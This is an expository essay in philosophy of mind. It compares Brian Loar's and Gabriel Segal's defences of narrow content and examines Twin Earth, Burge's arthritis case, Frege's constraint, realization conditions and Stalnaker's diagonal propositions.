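# Loar and Segal on Narrow Content and Truth Conditions

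## What is narrow content, and why was it proposed?

Narrow content is a kind of meaning that a thinker's mental states would have whatever the surrounding world was like. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what people mean and think depends partly on their physical and social surroundings, and philosophers of mind developed the idea of narrow content in response. Brian Loar and Gabriel Segal both defended narrow content but disagreed about which content is narrow. Loar held that thoughts have narrow content in addition to the content that belief reports express, whereas Segal (2000), in *A slim book about narrow content*, argued that the content that ordinarily explains reasoning and behaviour is already narrow.

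The content of a mental state is how the state represents the world as being. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature represents a substance as having a property, and it is true if the substance has that property. A thought's truth conditions are how the world must be for the thought to be true. A single concept, such as *rabbit*, has an extension, the set of things it is true of, rather than a truth value. Two terms can share an extension but differ in meaning. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, gives the stock example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are true of the same animals if every creature with one organ has the other.

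An intrinsic property of a thing does not depend on anything outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny. Its shape is arguably intrinsic, but its being in somebody's pocket is not, since an exact duplicate would have the same shape yet might be in a drawer. A content is narrow if the thinker's intrinsic properties fully determine it, so that every exact duplicate of the thinker shares it, whatever the surroundings. A content is wide if it depends partly on the surroundings, so that duplicates may differ in it. The terms go back to Putnam, who called jealousy, as people ordinarily speak of it, a psychological state "in the wide sense", because nobody can be jealous of a person who does not exist. A state is psychological in the narrow sense if a thinker could be in it without any other individual existing.

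Most people, if asked, would probably say that all content is narrow. Descartes seems to have assumed this when he supposed that all his perceptions and beliefs might be just as they are in a world quite unlike the one they depict. Narrow content seemed to need defending only after an argument challenged this assumption.

### Putnam's Twin Earth argument

Putnam (1973) argued in *Meaning and Reference* that the traditional theory of meaning rests on two assumptions that no notion of meaning can jointly satisfy. The first is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension.

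Putnam's example is a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H2O but XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. The example is set in 1750, when no one on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar is an ordinary English speaker on Earth. Twin Oscar is his exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and interior monologue. He also uses the word "water", though he has only ever encountered XYZ.

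1. In 1750 Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state, as the tradition understood that phrase.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true only of H2O, and Twin Oscar's word "water" is true only of XYZ.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine the extension of the speaker's words.
4. If meaning determines extension, the twins' words differ in meaning.
5. So people in the same psychological state can mean different things.

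Putnam's slogan for this was that "meanings" just ain't in the head.

The claim about extensions in 1750 is the one that needs support, since Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water". Putnam defends it by considering how people explain the word. Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" presupposes that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what speakers around there call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the explanation. But whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question, which may take any amount of investigation to settle. So if Oscar had called XYZ "water", he would have made a mistake that later chemists could have corrected, and the word need not have changed its meaning in between. The argument depends on what Earth is actually like. If some of the stuff that people called "water" had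 been H2O and some XYZ, the English word would have covered both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

One flaw in the example is that human bodies consist largely of water, so Twin Oscar could not be an exact duplicate of Oscar on a planet without H2O. This matters little, because Putnam has other cases. In one, Twin Earth's pots and pans are molybdenum where Earth's are aluminium, and its speakers have switched the two words. Eddy Zemach raised a more serious complaint early on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, he held that pointing at samples in 1750 would not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam simply stipulates that "water" was true of nothing else. Experimental philosophers who later put such cases to people got differing intuitions. The judgement about extensions is widely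 shared, but it concerns an imagined case, and a philosopher willing to give it up can block the argument.

Putnam drew his conclusion about words, and others, including Colin McGinn and Burge, extended it to thoughts. If Oscar sincerely says "water is wet", he expresses a belief, and if his sentence is about H2O, so is his belief. Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same part in his mental life but is about XYZ. On this reading, the content of their beliefs is wide, and it differs because of their natural surroundings, specifically the hidden make-up of the stuff each has been drinking.

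### Burge's arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reached a similar conclusion using an example that involves no invented chemistry. In it, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly believes that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor this, the doctor replies that it can't have, since arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

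Burge then imagines the patient living through the same physical history in a different community. He has the same diseases, hears the same word forms, and says the same sentence to his doctor. The only relevant difference is that the people around him, including doctors and dictionary-makers, apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, in the joints and elsewhere. Burge argues that in that community the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. The word does not mean arthritis there, no other word of his does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. His belief about his thigh is a different one, and it may well be true, whereas the actual patient's belief is false.

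Since everything inside the patient's skin stays the same, the difference in content comes from other speakers' usage. Putnam had already noticed that speakers rely on experts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" was true of elms and not of beeches because some people in his community could tell them apart. Burge extends this point from words to thoughts, including thoughts about many things with no hidden chemical nature, such as sofas and contracts. A person who is partly wrong about what counts as a sofa or a contract can still, on his view, have beliefs about sofas and contracts.

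The case assumes that a speaker who is minimally competent with a public word uses it with its public meaning, and that the belief he expresses has the corresponding content. Segal rejects this assumption. It implies that when a layman, Alf, and a consultant rheumatologist both say "Mr Jones has arthritis", they express the same belief, even though only the consultant holds that arthritis is by definition confined to the joints. Burge's patient gives up his claim as soon as the doctor corrects him, which is some evidence that he meant to talk about what everyone else calls "arthritis". It is weaker evidence that he already had the doctor's concept.

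### Three responses

Some philosophers, including Burge and Robert Stalnaker, accept these arguments in full and hold that all or nearly all content is wide. Their view is less crude than the slogan that meanings aren't in the head. According to a review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, Burge thinks that the twins' thoughts differ in sense as well as in what they refer to. The difference is in the thinkers' heads, but it can't be described without mentioning the outside world.

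Loar granted that the words "believes that water is wet" express a wide content, but added that thoughts also have a narrow "psychological content", his term for how they represent things from the thinker's own point of view. On this two-factor view, one thought has both a wide and a narrow content. A common reason for adding the narrow factor is to explain behaviour, and Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the argument in 1987. People act as they do because of the contents of their beliefs and desires, and a thing's causal powers depend on its intrinsic properties. An astronaut who easily lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not thereby stronger than somebody who fails to lift them on Earth, since a fair test puts both in the same place. Likewise, Oscar gets H2O when he turns on a tap and Twin Oscar gets XYZ, but each would have got what the other got if they had changed places.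 If the twins have the same causal powers but different wide contents, then some other content, which they share, must explain their behaviour.

Burge replied that sciences often classify things by their normal surroundings. For example, it would be reasonable to distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. This is a good reason to think psychology may use wide contents, but it does not explain why the twins, whose wide contents differ, reach for the tap in exactly the same way. A defender of narrow content can still ask what the twins have in common.

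Segal responds that the examples never showed ordinary content to be wide, so no second kind is needed. He calls this view radical internalism. Like Segal, Kent Bach and Tim Crane deny that Burge's patient shares his doctor's concept of arthritis.

### Frege's constraint

Loar and Segal both use the logician Gottlob Frege's principle that no one can rationally accept and reject the same content at the same time. So if someone can rationally accept one thought while rejecting another, the two thoughts differ in content.

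In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London, learns English from the people around him rather than by translation, and comes to believe what he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never learns that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Described in the ordinary way, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, which is a contradiction. But he has made no error in reasoning, and reflection alone could not reveal his mistake. By Frege's constraint, the thought he accepts in French and the thought he rejects in English must differ in content, and the ordinary description misses this difference. Loar based his case for psychological content partly on such examples.

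Segal uses the same idea to explain action. In a draft of his *Keep Making Sense*, Oedipus wants to fly to Hesperus and believes that a certain ship is about to leave for Hesperus, so he boards it. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. But if we know only that Oedipus wants to fly to Hesperus and believes that the ship is leaving for Phosphorus, we can't explain why he boards it, because he may not know that they are the same planet. Concepts that refer to the same thing can therefore differ in the content that matters for psychology. The published version (Segal 2009) combines this broadly Fregean notion of content with the claim that it is narrow for all concepts except those of particular individuals.

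Speaks (2013) notes in *Individuating Fregean sense* that it is highly controversial whether Frege's constraint, his criterion for sameness and difference of sense, is true. Speaks also argues that it is surprisingly hard even to interpret the criterion so that it implies anything substantial. Explaining "without irrationality" as "while having thoughts with different contents", for example, would make the criterion circular.

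Even if the constraint holds, it does not establish that any content is narrow. It is a test for when one thinker's contents differ, whereas the claim that Oscar and Twin Oscar share a content is about sameness between two thinkers. Stalnaker, criticising Loar, agreed that Pierre's case requires us to distinguish how Pierre takes the world to be from what the sentences of a belief report express, but saw no reason why how Pierre takes the world to be should be independent of his surroundings. The constraint does give Loar and Segal a reason to think that content is finer than reference, which leaves room for a content that the twins could share although they refer to different liquids.

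### The dilemma about truth conditions

Suppose the twins share a content that has truth conditions. On this idea, as Jerzak (2020) states it in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, a thinker's intrinsic state fixes what the world must be like for the thinker's thoughts to be true. Now suppose each twin has a flask of XYZ in front of him and thinks that it contains water. According to Putnam, Oscar's thought is false and Twin Oscar's is true. But if both thoughts have the same truth condition and the flasks are alike, the thoughts are either both true or both false. If both are false, Twin Oscar is wrong about the stuff that he and everyone he knows have always called "water". If both are true, Oscar's concept was never a concept of H2O alone. Either way, the shared content seems to give one twin's thought the wrong truth value. A two-factor theorist can answer that the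 shared truth condition belongs to a second content and that Putnam's verdict still holds for the ordinary one, but must then say what the second content requires of the flask.

If the shared content instead has no truth conditions, one of many candidates for it is conceptual role, the connections a state has, in reasoning, with other thoughts, perception and action. Ned Block set out this programme in 1986. Twins share conceptual roles if those roles extend only as far as the senses and muscles. The idea fits logical words best. If thinkers who believe P and believe Q tend to form a belief that joins the two with a certain mental symbol, and thinkers who hold the joined belief tend to believe P and believe Q, it is reasonable to interpret the symbol as "and". The role of a concept like *water*, though, includes a huge number of inferences, and if all of them count, nearly any change of belief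 changes the content. Those inferences alone also don't determine which substance must be wet for the thought that water is wet to be true. Block asked whether narrow content, understood this way, is "really content", but left the question open.

In 1987, Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to truth conditions. The function yields a thought about H2O for a thinker who acquired the concept of water on Earth and a thought about XYZ for one who acquired it on Twin Earth. The proposal illustrates the difficulty, because the function the twins share is not true or false of anything without a context.

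A belief without truth conditions does not represent the world as being one way rather than another, so it lacks content in the original sense of the word. Frege's constraint raises a further problem, because it concerns what a thinker can rationally accept and reject, and to accept something is to take it to be true. If what the twins share cannot be true or false, neither of them could accept it.

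## Why does Loar say belief reports miss psychological content?

Loar's argument for a second kind of content starts from belief reports, sentences such as "Paul believes that cats have tails". Burge's arthritis case depends on such reports, since "The patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh" is true in the patient's own community but false in the other. In "Social Content and Psychological Content", presented at a colloquium in 1985 and published in 1988, Loar agrees with Burge about which reports are true but denies that true reports settle which content explains what people do.

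Loar uses the term "social content" for what the that-clause of a belief report expresses, such as "that cats have tails" in the report about Paul, because the shared meanings of words partly determine it. Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, quotes Loar's definition of psychological content as "whatever individuates beliefs and other propositional attitudes in commonsense psychological explanation". To individuate beliefs is to settle when a person has one belief and when two. Commonsense psychological explanation is the everyday kind, as when we say that someone goes to the kitchen because she wants juice and believes there is some in the fridge. The definition does not make psychological content narrow, so Loar has to argue that it is.

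He thought that critics of narrow content had taken two principles for granted.

- The sameness principle: if two reports use the same general term in the same place, and are otherwise alike, then the beliefs they report have the same psychological content.
- The difference principle: if two reports differ in such a term, then the beliefs they report differ in psychological content.

Both principles concern belief reports read obliquely, or *de dicto*, so that the choice of words can affect whether a report is true. For example, Oedipus may believe that a ship is leaving for Hesperus without believing that it is leaving for Phosphorus.

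David Pitt (2019) points out in *Loar's Compromised Internalism* that the sameness principle has a harmless interpretation, on which someone who says that two people believe cats are furry normally means to attribute the same belief to both. Loar attacks the stronger claim that if both reports are true, the two people believe the same thing. His counterexamples must therefore involve reports that are literally true. Loar himself thinks there is only a "loose fit" between that-clauses and psychological contents.

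### Paul's two concepts of cats

Loar first argues against the sameness principle with a variation on Kripke's story of Pierre. In Loar's version, Pierre sees a handsome part of London and forms a belief he expresses as "London is pretty", while keeping the belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". A reporter would use the same clause for both, "that London is pretty", but the two beliefs lead Pierre to different conclusions. According to Pessin and Goldberg's (2016) summary in *The Twin Earth Chronicles*, Pierre believed while in France that if he ever lived in "Londres" he would be living in Oscar Wilde's old city. He now believes that he lives in London, but he does not conclude that he lives where Wilde did.

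Since this case might only show something odd about names, Loar gives another with a general term. Paul speaks English, but he has learned to call the cats he knows "chats", the French word. He can recognise them, and he believes that all chats have tails. He also picks up beliefs about animals called "cats", not realising that they are the same kind of animal, and comes to believe that all cats have tails. A reporter would again use the same clause, "that all cats have tails", for both beliefs. Yet Paul may also believe that cats chase mice and that chats do not. If he wanted to get rid of mice, he might then go looking for a cat even though he already had a chat at home.

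Davies tells the story this way, with two words, but Pitt's version uses only one. In Pitt's version, Paul wrongly thinks that "cat" names two kinds of animal, and he has a separate concept for each. This makes the problem harder to avoid. When Paul uses the word "chats", a careful reporter can keep his two beliefs apart by saying that he believes all *chats* have tails. But if he says "cats" both times, quoting him exactly doesn't distinguish the beliefs.

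Paul's case refutes the sameness principle if both reports are true and his two beliefs differ in content. Anyone who accepts Frege's constraint should grant the second condition, because Paul could rationally accept that chats have tails while doubting that cats do. Someone could still reply that the same words can report different beliefs on different occasions, because the conversation makes clear which of Paul's concepts is in question. Accepting this reply means giving up the sameness principle, which is about words, but reports could then capture more of what Paul thinks than Loar allows.

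Loar then uses the same device on Burge's example. The patient and his doctor both believe that the patient has arthritis in his ankles, but the belief plays different roles for them. In Davies's illustration, the doctor would inject cortisone into the ankles, and the patient would also inject his thigh. A critic can argue that since one report is true of both men, they share a belief, and so conceptual role cannot be what distinguishes beliefs. Loar answers with a case in which one person holds both beliefs. Paul believes he has a disease called "arthrite" in his thigh and ankles and, being a hypochondriac, also believes he has "arthritis" in his ankles. He could give up one belief about his ankles and keep the other, although a reporter would use the same clause for both. Segal credits Loar with the device and compares it to Kripke's case of a man who takes the pianist Paderewski and the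 statesman Paderewski for two people.

According to Davies, Derk Pereboom objected in 1995 that a test for differences within one person does not carry over to differences between people. Suppose that an Englishman, Alfred, and a Frenchman have the same beliefs about arthritis but would express them in different languages. Psychology ought to treat their concepts as the same. But if Alfred went to France and picked up the Frenchman's beliefs without connecting "arthrite" with "arthritis", he would think for a while that he had two ailments, so the test would wrongly count the concepts as different. Davies replies that the men's concepts do differ, since neither man knows that the two words are equivalent.

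Loar cannot use this reply, because he needs the twins to share a content and the test would separate their concepts too. Oscar could travel to Twin Earth, learn Twin Oscar's word "water" as if it were new, and wonder whether the two liquids were the same. Loar does better to concede Pereboom's point and claim only that the arthrite case shows how one clause can cover two contents. The evidence that the patient and the doctor differ is then what each of them would infer and do, which does not depend on a trip to France.

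### The arthritis twins and the diary

Loar argues against the difference principle by comparing Burge's patient with the same patient in the other community, whose broader notion of the ailment philosophers call "tharthritis". The true report in one community is that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh, and in the other that he believes he has tharthritis there. Loar accepts that belief reports depend on social facts in this way, and calls this an important discovery, but he denies that the content used in psychological explanation also depends on them. Davies imagines giving the patient ointment for his condition. The patient rubs it on his thigh in either community, for what he sees as the same reasons.

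This does not yet refute the difference principle. A follower of Burge can offer two explanations where Loar sees one. In one case the patient rubs his thigh because he believes that he has arthritis in it, and in the other because he believes that he has tharthritis in it. Both are good explanations, and they have the same form, but that doesn't show that the two beliefs have the same content. Loar would beg the question by assuming that they do.

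Loar imagines that we have a diary and know that its writer lives either on Earth or on Twin Earth, but not which. We could still explain what the writer did. If one entry records a walk to the well on a hot day, we understand that the writer was thirsty and expected to find something to drink. But we don't know whether "water" in the diary refers to H2O or XYZ, so we don't know which that-clauses are true of the writer. Loar concludes that the explanation doesn't depend on the that-clauses, and that the twins share the content that explains what they do.

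Even if we don't need to know which content someone's belief has, it doesn't follow that there is only one content it could have. Someone who finds an old account book with the currency torn off can still understand why the merchant stopped buying wool when its price doubled. This shows that the currency didn't explain his decision, not that he paid in no particular currency. Similarly, the diary is good evidence that the difference between H2O and XYZ doesn't help explain why the writer walked to the well. The difference may still help explain other things, such as why the writer came home with a bucket of H2O.

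Loar defines psychological content as whatever individuates beliefs in everyday explanations of this kind. If those explanations ignore the difference between the planets, then belief reports can differ while psychological content stays the same. So the diary example refutes the difference principle for psychological content in Loar's sense. But it doesn't rule out that the twins share only a pattern of reasoning, which represents nothing.

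### How the thinker conceives things

Loar individuates psychological content by a belief's conceptual role together with how the thinker conceives things as being. The patient's neighbours could change their use of "arthritis" without altering either, as long as he never heard about it, so Loar takes psychological content to be narrow.

A conceptual role alone may not look like content, for the reasons discussed with Block's proposal. Loar answers by appealing to the thinker's own point of view. Paul conceives of the world as containing "two distinct facts"; he does not experience his beliefs about chats and cats as two items with different inferential connections. According to Katalin Balog, in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content; a book of essays by Brian Loar*, Loar found it hard to see how people could consider how they conceive things without considering, in some sense, what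 their thoughts are about. He relied on a principle he called the transparency of content, on which anything that looks like content from an "unconfused" point of view really is content.

The argument depends heavily on the word "unconfused." Oscar in 1750 knows no chemistry, and Burge's patient is wrong about what his own word means. A critic could say that the principle excludes perspectives like theirs. Loar would have to distinguish ignorance about water or arthritis from confusion about one's own thinking, which neither man need have. The distinction seems reasonable. But anyone who thinks that what a person is thinking depends partly on his surroundings will not accept it, so the transparency principle is unlikely to persuade a convinced follower of Burge.

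Loar explains how the diary could be intelligible. He holds that we understand other people by projecting our self-understanding onto them, which means imagining how things would be for us if we had their beliefs. The diary's reader can do this without knowing what is in the well.

Loar also uses the thinker's point of view to explain why no ordinary clause can state psychological content. The words in a clause have their public meanings, so "arthritis" in a report means what competent speakers use it to mean, whatever the believer takes it to mean. A longer clause, such as one saying that the patient believes he has a painful disease of the joints and bones in his thigh, has the same problem, because "disease" and "painful" are public words too and someone could construct a new Burge-style case for either of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest Lepore, Barry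 Loewer and others made a similar point against Fodor's idea that a short description of how things seem could give the narrow content of a thought about water. Loar, as Balog reads him, despaired of finding such descriptions. In a passage that Pitt quotes, he wrote that "we lack forms of words conventionally designed for reporting personal conceivings". He did not think that every concept depends on society in this way. In an essay on Loar's work, Arthur Sullivan discusses his distinction between "socially deferential" concepts and those that are not.

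Some philosophers of language have independent reasons to expect only a loose fit between belief reports and the contents of beliefs. If Pierre believes that Leonard Cohen's raincoat is blue, then according to *Two concepts of belief* (1999) somebody else can truly say, "Pierre believes that this is blue." The word "this" reveals the speaker's perspective on the raincoat but not Pierre's. Heck sees no general reason why a report "N believes that S" can be true only if S has exactly the same content as one of N's beliefs.

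These examples show that a true report can leave out how the believer conceives things. Loar makes the much stronger claim that no clause can state how the believer conceives them, which Pitt finds very implausible. If the contents of beliefs are propositions, and that-clauses express propositions, there should be a clause for what a person thinks as he thinks it. When people grasp the public meanings of their own words accurately, as they surely sometimes do, a clause should be able to express exactly what they have in mind, at least when they report their own beliefs. Pitt also notes that Paul's case seems to presuppose this, since one of Paul's two concepts could be the standard one.

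Loar can reply that a clause may match a person's conception without reporting it. "He believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" is true both of someone who understands "arthritis" as his doctor does and of Burge's patient, who misunderstands it, so a hearer cannot learn from the report how either of them conceives of the disease. When a clause does convey a conception, it is because the hearer understands the words as the believer does and can project that understanding onto him. This is a good defence of the claim that no clause has the function of stating psychological content. It does not show that no clause could state it, and Pitt seems right that Loar gives too little support for that stronger claim. The two-factor view does not need the stronger claim, because a loose fit between clauses and psychological content is enough to separate psychological from social content.

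### Can one belief have two contents?

Pitt mainly objects to social content. He agrees with Loar that a belief has content that depends only on the thinker, but denies that it has any other kind. The argument for social content is that reports such as "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" seem true even when the believer's own conception is different. This argument relies on Burge's principle that the reports we naturally make are literally true, other things being equal.

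Pitt's counterexample is Marge, who says you can tell the quality of a diamond by how many faucets it has, and doesn't take the word back when someone queries it. She was thinking of facets, and her false belief was about which word to use. It is entirely natural to say that Marge believes the quality of a diamond depends on how many faucets it has, but on reflection we don't think she believes this. So a report can be natural without being literally true. Pitt adds an objection that goes back to Fodor in 1982. If arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints, the report about arthritis in the thigh, read literally, credits the patient with an incoherent belief, and ordinary charity counts against that reading.

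Loar could reply that Burge already made an exception for malapropisms, and that Marge's mistake is easy to treat as one because English has another word for what she had in mind. The arthritis patient has no such word, and he doesn't tell the doctor that he meant another disease all along. Marge's case shows that a report can be natural without being literally true, but showing that the arthritis reports are false requires a further argument. Paul's case is even less open to Pitt's objection, at least as Davies tells it. Paul recognises cats and makes no mistake about what a cat is. He has only failed to connect two concepts, so a report that he believes cats have tails credits him with nothing incoherent. Pitt's objection therefore does less damage to the refutation of the sameness principle than to Loar's claim that the patient's belief has a social content.

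Burge himself allowed that when a person incompletely understands a notion, "he has some other content that more or less captures his understanding". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that once we credit the patient with this other content, we have little motive to insist that he also has the concept of arthritis. A defender of Loar has to explain what social content is for. According to Balog, Loar ties it to language and communication. Hearers do learn from reports what a person is talking about and what would make him wrong by shared standards. Pitt can accept this. He thinks that inexact reports often count as true for practical purposes, because we usually want only to predict what someone will do and to what. The remaining disagreement is whether a report good enough for those purposes is also true, and the cases considered so far do not settle it.

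Pitt asks what follows for a single belief if such reports are literally true. In his version of Paul's story, Paul has two concepts of a cat. One is the usual concept of a feline mammal. The other is of a feline amphibian, because Paul thinks that some cat-like creatures are giant salamanders from East Asia that mimic cats, and he suspects his neighbour of keeping one. He mutters, "There's that cat again; stalking crickets, no doubt!" His aunt Lydia overhears him and reports that he believes a cat is stalking crickets in the neighbour's yard. The social content of his belief is then about a feline mammal and its psychological content is about a feline amphibian, although Paul knows that nothing is both. Loar had defended the rationality of his own Paul by arguing that the two beliefs are isolated from each other in his reasoning. That defence doesn't work here, because there is only one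 belief. And since people's understanding of words often differs a little from the public meaning, Pitt thinks that Loar would have to find such double contents everywhere.

The two contents are less contradictory than Pitt suggests, since a yard can hold both a mammal and an amphibian. They conflict only if Paul's belief is about that particular animal, as his muttering implies. Even then, Loar can say that Paul would be irrational only if he accepted both contents from his own point of view, and he accepts only one. Lydia's clause can classify his belief by what "cat" means in English without describing his reasoning. Pitt would ask why this classification should count as a content of the belief rather than of Paul's words. Loar's best answer is that people normally intend their words to have their public meanings and accept correction when they get them wrong. This answer fits Burge's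 patient better than it fits Paul, who has a definite idea of what he is looking at.

A harder problem is that, if the animal is an ordinary cat stalking crickets, Paul's belief seems to be both true and false. What Lydia says he believes is true, but the animal is not as he conceives it. Loar avoids this result by giving truth conditions only to social content. He gives psychological content realization conditions instead, which are the possible situations in which things would be as the thinker conceives them.

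## Do Loar's psychological contents have truth conditions?

Loar introduced realization conditions to answer an objection he stated himself. According to the objection, a thought has content only if it is directed at things in the world, and this directedness consists in its truth conditions. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts have different truth conditions, so whatever the twins share is not content. Loar's reply in "Social Content and Psychological Content", which Davies traces step by step, ends with what Loar calls "context-indeterminate realization conditions".

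### How Loar arrives at realization conditions

Loar first denies that content needs truth conditions, or at least the "socially determined truth-conditions" that a that-clause gives. His transparency principle holds that the believer's own point of view is enough. A follower of Burge will reject that principle, so Loar also has an answer for people who think that content must represent the world as being a certain way.

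Suppose we read that Burge's patient, whom Loar calls Bert, thinks he has arthritis, but we don't know how Bert's neighbours use the word. We can't tell whether his belief is true, or even which belief to report him as having. Loar thinks we still know how the world would be if Bert were right. Bert's way of thinking determines a set of possible worlds, those in which his thoughts are or would be true "if they are or were not misconceptions". Loar calls this set the belief's realization conditions. Davies compares them to what would satisfy a desire. We can know what would satisfy Bert's wish to be cured without knowing whether he will be.

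So Oscar's thoughts about water have truth conditions in their actual context, and on Earth these require H2O. Their realization conditions also include situations with XYZ, since nothing in Oscar's 1750 conception of water distinguishes the two liquids. Sullivan finds the same division throughout Loar's work, which is externalist about reference and truth conditions but internalist about meaning and content.

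Loar then considers a diary page with the date torn off. The entry says that the day is hot and sunny and the writer has phoned Maria to invite her to the beach. We understand why the writer phoned, although we don't know which day had to be sunny for the thought to be true. If two people think "it is sunny today" on different days, their thoughts have different truth conditions but also something in common. In a 1987 paper, Loar described this common element as a function from contexts to sets of possible worlds. For a thought on 1 July, the function gives the worlds in which 1 July is sunny, and for a thought on 2 July, it gives the worlds in which 2 July is sunny. Loar calls this a context-indeterminate truth condition.

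This is close to Fodor's proposal, but Loar thinks Fodor left something out. If the concept *water* stood for whatever kind of stuff the context supplied, as "today" stands for whatever day it is, then *alcohol* would work the same way and the two concepts would have the same narrow content. Yet Oscar conceives of them quite differently, since he washes in one and gets drunk on the other. Loar's final proposal therefore applies the idea of a missing context to realization conditions and requires a "combination of indexicality and substantive conceptual content". Loar uses this phrase in a footnote and does not spell out how the combination works.

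### Oscar and the beaker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the idea more precise with an example that treats Earth and Twin Earth as two ways our own planet might have turned out. Oscar looks at a beaker of colourless, odourless liquid and has a thought he would express as "that beaker contains water". His water concept is anchored in a liquid if that liquid filled the lakes and fell as rain where he acquired the concept. Moving him somewhere else would not change the anchor, at least not immediately.

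This example has three contexts. Each is a centred world, which is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it.

1. Oscar's water concept is anchored in XYZ, and the beaker holds XYZ.
2. His concept is anchored in H2O, and the beaker holds H2O.
3. His concept is anchored in H2O, and the beaker holds sulphuric acid.

The truth of Oscar's thought depends on the anchor, which determines what the thought is about, and on the liquid in the beaker. Each row of the table takes the anchor from one context, and each column takes the liquid from one context.

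| Context of the thought | World 1: beaker holds XYZ | World 2: beaker holds H2O | World 3: beaker holds sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anchor XYZ | **True** | False | False |
| 2. Anchor H2O | False | **True** | False |
| 3. Anchor H2O | False | True | **False** |

Each row gives the thought's wide truth conditions in one context. In context 1 Oscar thinks, in effect, that the beaker contains XYZ, which is true only in world 1. The other two rows are identical because they have the same anchor. The diagonal, in bold, gives the thought's truth value in the world where Oscar thinks it. Its values are true, true, false, a pattern that no row has.

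Oscar knows no chemistry, so he can't tell which row he is in. But he knows that his thought is true if the beaker holds the liquid his concept is anchored in, and false otherwise. The diagonal represents this condition, which is roughly that the beaker in front of him contains the stuff he has always called "water".

The twins share the whole table, including its diagonal. But different rows apply to them, because Oscar's concept is anchored in H2O and Twin Oscar's in XYZ. So their water concepts have different extensions, and their thoughts have different wide truth conditions.

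Loar can also use the diagonal to answer the dilemma about the two flasks of XYZ. Suppose we add a context in which Oscar's concept is anchored in H2O but the beaker holds XYZ. His thought is false there, while Twin Oscar's thought about the same liquid is true, as Putnam said. The twins can still share a truth condition, because the condition concerns the thinker's own anchor. Similarly, two people can both think "I am in Wales" when one is right and the other wrong. The drawback is that the twins then share a condition on the thinker's situation and not on the world alone. If both planets exist in one universe, the twins live in the same possible world, and their contexts differ only in which person is marked.

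### Stalnaker's diagonal propositions

Stalnaker originally introduced diagonals to solve a puzzle about conversation. In *Assertion Revisited*, he imagines that Daniels tells O'Leary that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If both names stand for Venus in every possible world, then what Daniels says could not have been false. Yet O'Leary learns something from it. Before Daniels spoke, O'Leary had not ruled out a world in which people call one body, seen in the evening, "Hesperus" and a different body, seen in the morning, "Phosphorus". In that world the same sentence would express something that could not be true. A table for the two worlds has a row of trues for what the sentence expresses in the actual world and a row of falses for what it expresses in the other, so its diagonal reads true, false. The information Daniels gives O'Leary is the diagonal proposition, which is true in a world if and only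 if what the sentence expresses in that world is true there.

The idea also fits the case of Pierre, whose beliefs about London are one of Loar's examples. In Stalnaker's version, Pierre says in London that Londres is pretty but this city is not, and Jacques replies in French that this city is Londres. Jacques's reply is necessarily true, but its diagonal is false in a world where Pierre is in some other city, and Pierre thought he was in such a world until Jacques replied.

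In his 1990 paper "Narrow Content", Stalnaker suggested that Loar's psychological contents are diagonal propositions. As Davies presents it, Stalnaker distinguished two questions about Bert's thought. The first is in which worlds the thought's actual content is true, and the answer gives a row. The second is, for each world, whether the content the thought has there is true there, and the answer gives the diagonal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not clear that anyone had proposed diagonal propositions as an account of narrow content, so Stalnaker was interpreting Loar, not reporting him.

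The interpretation works well for Oscar. Things are as he conceives them in the first two contexts, where the diagonal is true, but not when the beaker holds acid. The interpretation also works for Bert, although Davies illustrates this with the wrong belief, that Bert has arthritis in his ankles. An inflamed ankle joint counts as arthritis in both communities. If Bert instead has a rheumatoid ailment in his thigh, his thought that he has arthritis there is false in his own community and true in the one with the broader usage, so the diagonal's values are false and true, respectively. Loar's realization conditions match these values, because Bert has a misconception in his own community but not in the other.

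This result is plausible only if Bert thinks of his ailment partly as the one that people around him call "arthritis". His readiness to accept the doctor's correction suggests that he does. If so, his psychological content is partly about his neighbours, but it can still be narrow, because he would think of the ailment this way whatever they meant by the word.

Paul's case fits less well. The diagonal is defined so that, in a thinker's own context, it always has the same truth value as the wide content. In Pitt's version of the story, Paul takes a cat stalking crickets to be an amphibian. The social content that his aunt Lydia reports is true, so the diagonal is true too, but things are not as Paul conceives them. Loar's condition that the thinker be under no misconception excludes this situation, whereas Stalnaker's construction includes it. Since Loar accepts reports like Lydia's as true,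 his psychological contents can't all be the diagonals of social contents.

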